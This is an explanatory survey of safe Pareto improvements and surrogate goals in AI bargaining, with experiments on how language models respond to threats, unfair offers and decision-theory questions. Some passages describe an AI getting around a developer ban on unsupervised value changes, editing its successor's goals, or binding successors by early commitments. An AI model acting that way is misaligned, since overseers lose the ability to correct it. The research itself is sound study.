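The two sides might still disagree about what should replace the war. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of one side that wants a lottery based on each side's chance of winning, while the other insists on even odds. If neither gives way, the war goes ahead. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem.

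### When each side would want to take part

An SPI benefits everyone if everyone adopts it, but each party might still prefer to stay out. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study this problem for players who submit computer programs that can read each other's code. Each player can add a renegotiation routine to the program it would otherwise have used. If the original programs would clash, the routines propose outcomes that are better for both players, who accept one if their proposals match. Otherwise, the players use their original programs.

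Adding the routine can't lower a player's expected payoff if the player is certain that others won't punish its willingness to renegotiate. That condition seems plausible, since the routine changes nothing for anyone who doesn't use it.

DiGiovanni and colleagues also partly solve the selection problem. In their more advanced version, each program lists a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program's list. Under similar assumptions, each player has reason to include outcomes that leave the other player no better off than if that other player had conceded everything. Because these outcomes are so poor for the other player, including them gives it no reason to bargain harder. If both players follow this reasoning, each does at least as well as in its least favourite efficient outcome, where an efficient outcome is one in which nobody could gain without someone else losing.

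This guarantees Kay at least 5 units, because Nan can't use more than 5, but it guarantees Nan nothing, because Kay could use all 10. Nan may think this very unfair, but she would at least avoid a war.

The result requires that the players commit independently and can perfectly verify each other's commitments. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study SPIs that need only promises whose breach others can observe, such as a promise not to take certain actions.

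Another condition is that taking part must not raise the other side's demands. One critic gives the example of bandits who ambush a caravan. If they come armed, giving in is worth 3 to each side and resisting is worth −2 to each side, so the merchant tells his drivers to give in. If the bandits agree to come unarmed, giving in is worth 4 to each side, but resisting is worth 9 to the merchant and −1 to the bandits. The merchant therefore tells his drivers to resist, and the bandits get −1 instead of the 3 they would have got by coming armed. The merchant may not do this deliberately, since drivers who resist now bring home more money and he may just hire more of them.

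DiGiovanni distinguishes two versions of the condition in his research agenda. Under participation independence, a party makes the same demands it would have made if the other side had not taken part. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part. For example, an AI might demand 60% whether or not its rival takes part, but have chosen 60% instead of 50% only because it expected the rival to take part. It would then satisfy participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. Researchers haven't settled which version a cautious rival would insist on.

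The condition also means that Bob should adopt his surrogate goal before he decides how often to yield to Alice's threats to burn money. If he decides first, he will choose never to yield, because he doesn't yet mind money being burned. Alice can foresee this and will go back to threatening him with the button. If he adopts the goal first, he will already mind the burning when he decides.

### Whether a reflecting system would adopt one

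Bob's existing goals give him a good reason to add the surrogate. It does him no harm if it leaves threats exactly as attractive as before, and it saves him $10,000 whenever he refuses and Alice follows through. Wanting to preserve his goals therefore wouldn't stop him from adding it, provided he understands what the change will do. If he reasons updatelessly, he may not need to change his goals at all, because, as Baumann points out, such an agent can follow a policy of treating threats against the surrogate as serious.

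In an agenda published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2026, DiGiovanni says that advanced AIs will probably use SPIs without special encouragement. DiGiovanni does not call this overwhelmingly likely, because becoming more capable may not make AIs reason carefully about unfamiliar ways of bargaining, and because AIs or people might rule out SPIs before anyone has thought about them properly.

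An AI could rule out a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) by making a crude commitment too soon. Two AIs in a commitment race might bind their successors to incompatible demands and to rejecting every substitute for a fight. The successors then couldn't adopt an SPI even if both wanted one.

Developers could rule out SPIs by accident. To keep an AI from becoming misaligned, they might strictly forbid it to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult any humans, but a developer might reasonably worry about any exception that lets an AI edit its own values unsupervised. The AI might also get around the ban by changing only how it responds to threats, though other AIs may find such a policy harder to verify than a change in its goals.

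### What inherited norms do to the scheme

An AI that never yields to extortion gives Alice no reason to threaten its surrogate goal, because that threat won't get her anything either. If she wrongly thinks the AI might yield, she may still threaten the surrogate and do no harm. But the AI can't steer her away from the button by yielding to button threats less often, since it already never yields to them.

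The AI could relax its norm against giving in for surrogate threats only. Suppose Bob never pays to stop Alice from pressing the button, but pays just under one third of the time when she threatens to burn her own money. Neither threat is profitable, so a sensible Alice leaves him alone. If she is determined to threaten him anyway, threatening to burn her money costs her less on average than threatening to press the button, and it leaves him with an average of about $9,670. He would have nothing if he refused and she pressed the button. Both gain from this exception, but an AI that values never yielding for its own sake would reject it.

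An AI with human reactions might also find the arrangement absurd. People get angry when someone threatens their family, but few would pay a stranger not to burn her own banknotes. Baumann mentions people's strong reactions to the burning of a flag or a holy book as a possible human parallel, though he admits this interpretation is debatable.

The inherited wish to punish extorters causes different problems. Threateners lose out when a target commits to punishing them or to never giving in, so they may retaliate to discourage such commitments. They would aim at what the target cared about before it made the commitment. Baumann therefore suggests adopting a surrogate goal before these tougher measures, so that threateners direct any retaliation at that goal instead. An AI that learned to punish extorters during training, before it had a surrogate goal, has reversed this order.

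Punishment can be compatible with a surrogate goal. Bob could retaliate equally against both kinds of threat, so Alice would have no reason to choose the harmful one over the harmless one. Punishment is a greater obstacle to agreements that require both sides to hold back. If Kay's and Nan's vows to punish bullies also forbid bargaining with them, they can't agree to replace their war with a simulation, even though both would be better off.

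Human norms against exploitation can also make SPIs more attractive, as long as they permit harmless substitutes. If Bob alone could make binding commitments, he might prefer to commit to an outrageous demand and leave Alice to give in. But Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a sense of fairness and a desire for retribution seem to credibly commit many people to resisting tricks that clearly leave them worse off. If Alice has inherited these feelings, Bob's demand will fail, and he has more reason to choose a change that doesn't hurt her.

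### Whether the surrogate goal would last

Once Bob has adopted the surrogate goal, he really does mind Alice burning her money. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* argues that an AI would want to delete such a goal from its successor. The event the AI wants to avoid would be very unlikely to happen if the successor's goals didn't mention that event, so the easiest way to prevent it is to build a successor that doesn't care about it.

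Deleting the goal would gain Bob very little against Alice, because she would go back to threatening his $10,000, which he still minds losing just as much. He would do better to add a second surrogate goal, perhaps preventing platinum spheres, because his current goals make burned banknotes a disaster but a sphere harmless, as burned banknotes once were to him.

A long series of surrogates might still protect what Bob originally cared about, as long as each was harmless. But Alice needs to know that he will still mind the burned money when she carries out her threat. If she expects him to have switched to another surrogate by then, she will threaten his $10,000 instead, because it is the only thing she can be sure he minds losing.

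As a possible remedy, Arbital suggests choosing an event that would occasionally happen anyway, so that the AI couldn't prevent it by forgetting about it. The AI would have to care enough to make a small effort to stop the event, but not so much that it neglected everything else. Arbital prefers that early AIs contain no description of what people dread most, so that extorters can't find it there.

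Baumann suggests that the AI could value keeping its surrogate goal for its own sake. It would then resist replacing the goal, much as an AI that values refusing extortion resists becoming one that yields. He concedes that blocking all further changes to its goals might prevent improvements nobody has thought of yet. An updateless AI can avoid the problem because it never has to start caring about burned banknotes. It responds to Alice's threat as if it cared, and its original goals give it no reason to stop as long as the policy keeps her away from the button.

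## How language models respond to threats and unfair offers

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may already have inherited people's dispositions towards threats and unfair offers. Oesterheld and colleagues found some evidence about this while trying to give models the surrogate goal of stopping Alice from burning her own money.

### Threats to unmodified models

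In early trials, before the researchers added a surrogate goal, some models seemed never to give in to threats. The researchers were unsure whether this was a reasonable strategy. It was inconvenient for their study because a model that never gives in already responds to all threats in the same way, so adding a surrogate goal would not change its behavior.

Models also sometimes gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas unless a candidate suspends his campaign. Even strong models often gave in to these as much as to threats of real harm. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that human writing contains very few threats that are really pointless. For example, a character who demands $100 and threatens to bake nine loaves of extremely salty bread probably has some reason to think that his target would mind.

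A model that gives in over pizzas doesn't seem to be weighing the threatened harm against the demand. It may have learned how people in texts usually respond to threats without learning why. Never giving in looks more like the human norm of refusal, but it could be just a habit. In the scenarios, someone threatened a person the model was advising, so a model that tells a restaurant owner to stand firm might act differently if someone threatened its own goals.

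The researchers then changed the prompts to make the responses vary. The new instructions told models to maximize expected utility, avoid human biases, ignore threats that would do the user no harm, and always give in to highly effective ones. Highly effective threats included a kidnapper's demand for $50,000 and a hacker's demand for $10,000 not to publish a company's customer data. After that, how often a model gave in depended heavily on these instructions, so the main experiment provides little evidence about what models had inherited.

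The instructions also favor one side of the dispute about blackmail. They tell the model to reason as a causal decision theorist would, by comparing what it would lose by conceding with the harm it can expect once the threat has arrived. They don't mention that a policy of refusing might have prevented the threat. One of their examples, an employee who will join a competitor unless she gets a raise, may not be extortion. By Elhauge's definition, she is merely giving a warning if she would leave anyway.

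The paper is from April 2026, but the models it names are old. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and their other models included Claude 3 Opus and a November 2023 version of GPT-4. Current models may respond to threats quite differently.

### Giving a model a surrogate goal

For the main experiment, GPT-4 drafted 101 scenarios, which the researchers filtered and corrected. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about David's restaurant unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A further version of each scenario contains a pointless threat. The researchers collected 20 answers per scenario, each of which either gave in or didn't, and tried four ways of making models respond to the burning of money as they had responded to the ordinary threat:

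- A single prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained the model further on examples in which it responded to both threats alike.
- A three-step method used separate prompts to detect a threat to burn money, rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and respond to the rewritten scenario.
- A variant of the three-step method used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

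If *p* is the probability of giving in to the ordinary threat before the change, and *p*′ the probability of giving in to the surrogate threat after it, success means that (*p*′ − *p*)² is close to zero on average. With only 20 answers, chance makes this look worse than it is. Suppose a model gives in exactly half the time to both threats. The observed rates will still usually differ, and their squared difference will average 0.025, which looks like a gap of 16 percentage points. The researchers therefore subtracted an estimate of the chance variation:

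(*x* − *y*)² − *s*ₓ²/20 − *s*ᵧ²/20

Here *x* and *y* are the observed rates, and *s*ₓ² and *s*ᵧ² are the sample variances of the answers. The corrected figure can be slightly negative by chance. A true value of 0.001 would mean a typical gap of about three percentage points.

| Method | Match between responses to the two threats | Typical change when money might burn but nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|
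| Single prompt | Much worse than the others | Just over 5 percentage points, or more than 10 if the model couldn't reason in writing first |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The right-hand column comes from 1,216 scenarios that test whether burning money has started to affect a model's choices in general. The three-step method does well because it changes the model's behaviour only when the first step detects a surrogate threat. However, GPT-3.5 refused to do the rewriting so often that the researchers got usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. With the single prompt, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on some unrelated standard tests, apparently because it declined to answer more of the questions, while GPT-4 did as well as before.

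Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall. One advantage is that the model giving the final answer isn't told that the real threat was harmless, since that information might make it less likely to give in. This is a sensible way to control a present-day model, but a system that could inspect the whole arrangement would detect that Alice was only burning her own money. It would then need a reason to go along with the scheme, such as the updateless one.

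Fine-tuned models recognise the surrogate threat and respond as if it were harmful. In two of the three main versions of the training, the example answers came from responses to ordinary threats and never mentioned surrogate goals. A model trained this way has probably acquired something like a habit, since the examples didn't include the reason for the behaviour. No model played Alice, the threatener, so the experiment doesn't show that threateners would switch to burning money.

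### Unfair offers

In the ultimatum game, people reject offers below 20% about half the time. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared people with four models, from the GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families. All except DeepSeek were willing to accept less than people were. If models inherit the fairness norm, some seem to inherit a weaker version. This might be because human writing about the game includes both the textbook argument for accepting any positive amount and reports of people rejecting low offers.

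People reject unfair offers more often when they are sad or disgusted. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested whether emotions affect language models the same way. The experimenters varied the total to be split and offered the model every whole amount from 1 up to just under half. Most models rejected more offers when the experimenters induced sadness or disgust than in a neutral state.

The match with human behavior is surprisingly detailed, but the paper suggests that models may have learned it from descriptions of these well-known experiments. If so, a model could imitate a disgusted person without having inherited anything like the anger that, in Frank's account, commits people to rejecting low offers. A model also gains nothing from the money in these games, so rejecting an offer doesn't involve the sacrifice that makes human rejections interesting.

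Training on human judgments could weaken the norm if people disliked seeing machines punish unfairness. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) found no sign of this. People judged rejecting an offer to be no less appropriate for a model acting on someone's behalf than for a human. They were also no more likely to approve of a human rejecting a low offer when it came from a model rather than another human. Raters with these attitudes would have no special reason to train a model out of rejecting unfair offers, at least in a game like the one studied.

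### Which decision theory models favour

In December 2024, Oesterheld and other researchers released a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's decision is evidence about what a predictor expected or what a copy of the agent will do. According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, models that were better at decision theory and more capable in general were more likely to take only one box in Newcomb's problem.

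According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the current version of the dataset, DTBench, has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about attitudes, such as whether one should take one box. Random guessing would get 40% of the first group right. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 got 98%. The best models can therefore identify very reliably what each theory recommends in these problems.

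More capable models still lean away from CDT and towards EDT. Across all the models researchers compared, the correlation between scores on the two groups of questions is about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. It is 0.97 for Anthropic's models but only 0.55 for OpenAI's. To test whether all models are equally biased towards EDT and the better ones just apply the bias more reliably, the researchers compared models that understood a given scenario equally well. General capability still predicted which theory a model agreed with.

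For extortion, however, "towards EDT" is ambiguous, because DTBench mostly doesn't separate EDT from functional decision theory (FDT). In Mechanical Blackmail, EDT and CDT agents pay, while an FDT agent refuses. When researchers ask models directly which decision theory they prefer, the answer is usually FDT or updateless decision theory, but the models' other answers don't always match that preference. Emery Cooper, who checked the benchmark's questions, looked at 17 on which Claude Opus 4.7's answers had not fully agreed with EDT. FDT and EDT give the same answer on 13 of them, so a preference for FDT can't explain most of the disagreement.

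*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* also describes an informal test of seven models from early 2026. All seven took one box. The experimenter then asked six of them the Smoking Lesion problem, in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer but smoking itself does no harm. (The seventh, Qwen3-Max, declined to give a personal answer.) A simple version of EDT advises against smoking because it would be bad news about one's genes, while CDT and FDT both permit it. All six chose to smoke. FDT recommends both taking one box and smoking. The same reasoning would lead a model to refuse to pay in Evidential Blackmail, where paying is good news but prevents nothing.

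When the experimenter reduced the $1 million prize to $1,001 and left $1,000 in the other box, two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, switched to taking both boxes. DeepSeek assumed that the predictor was right 99% of the time and calculated that taking one box was worth about $990 on average and taking both about $1,010. Grok 4 calculated the same values but still took one box.

At these stakes, FDT also recommends taking both boxes unless the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. So Grok seems to have kept the rule after its own calculation had removed the usual reason for it. Someone who refuses to pay an extorter who predicts too poorly to be deterred is also following a rule without the usual reason for it. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* acknowledges that its prompts may have influenced the answers and that a proper test would repeat the questions thousands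 of times.

There is some evidence that models inherited their preference for one box. In an earlier informal test, *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one-boxing*, every model took one box but none cited FDT or updateless decision theory. A commenter noticed that some called the predictor "Omega", a name that philosophers seldom use but that people use on LessWrong, an online forum where many favour taking one box. Other proposed explanations for the trend are that companies train their models on Claude's answers, and that training models to work together teaches them to cooperate with their copies.

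### Whether more thought changes the answer

The experiment that trained Kimi K2.6 in prisoner's dilemmas against itself also tested how firmly the model held its new views. The model called cooperating with a copy irrational in none of 20 answers before the training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. But when asked whether the LessWrong forum recommends irrational behaviour in this game, it said no every time, both before and after. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that the model seemed, in its written reasoning, to talk itself into agreeing with the forum that cooperation was rational.

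Even after training, Kimi could still find and accept the argument for cooperating, but whether it did depended on how the experimenters worded the question. Wording also mattered in another informal test, where Claude Fable 5 took both boxes in Newcomb's problem by default but took one when the prompt told it to ignore what philosophers think and consider its own position. This is odd because the model consistently chose FDT when the Kimi experimenters asked which theory was correct.

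None of these tests concerned extortion, and none let a model choose a successor's dispositions, though one DTBench question comes fairly close to offering that choice. In it, an AI assistant notices that a programmer's code will train a new AI to behave more as CDT recommends, and the model has to decide whether the assistant must warn her. Claude Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. The benchmark counts this as the CDT answer, but Cooper considers the question confounded, because a model could prefer EDT and still answer that the assistant has no duty to warn her.

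Reasoning for longer before answering is also a limited kind of reflection. If Kimi reasons its way to cooperating in one conversation, its parameters stay the same, so it may defect in the next. Training changes the parameters, but in these experiments people chose what to reinforce. A self-improving system would choose which of its conclusions to make permanent, and the experiments did not test that step.

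Present language models give better evidence about what AI systems inherit from humans than about what a superintelligence would keep. They have picked up some human dispositions along with the arguments for and against them, and they don't combine these into a consistent view. A much more capable system that examined itself would probably notice the inconsistencies, but we can't infer from present models how it would resolve them. The trend away from causal decision theory might mean that better reasoners reject it, or that larger models have learned more thoroughly what people on LessWrong think. Researchers could try to separate these explanations by training models on text that leaves out the debate about decision theory.

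### Planned tests of commitments

The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test behaviour closer to what would matter in dealings between powerful AIs. In the agenda, DiGiovanni proposes checking whether models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements (changes to bargaining that leave every side better off), including when a user explicitly asks for such a commitment. Other tests would check whether a model makes a high-stakes decision without first looking for alternatives, even when it has the time and tools to do so, and whether it is overconfident about questions that experts still dispute.

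The tests would start with ordinary conversations, then move to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to subagents. The negotiations could provide some evidence about how a model would constrain its successors, because it has to decide how strictly to constrain a subagent. For example, it might tell the subagent to demand 60% of a resource whatever happens, or let it accept a harmless substitute for a fight.

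This work is at an early stage. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on models' willingness to make such commitments, and says a staff shortage is holding back progress. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) is a guide to the next steps, including a rough account of which behaviour is unambiguously bad. DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and says it is unclear how well evidence from current AIs will transfer to future ones.

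DiGiovanni also found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material. Answering nearly every DTBench question correctly evidently doesn't guarantee good judgment about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. A model could know what each decision theory implies about blackmail and still commit its subagent to a demand that leads to conflict.
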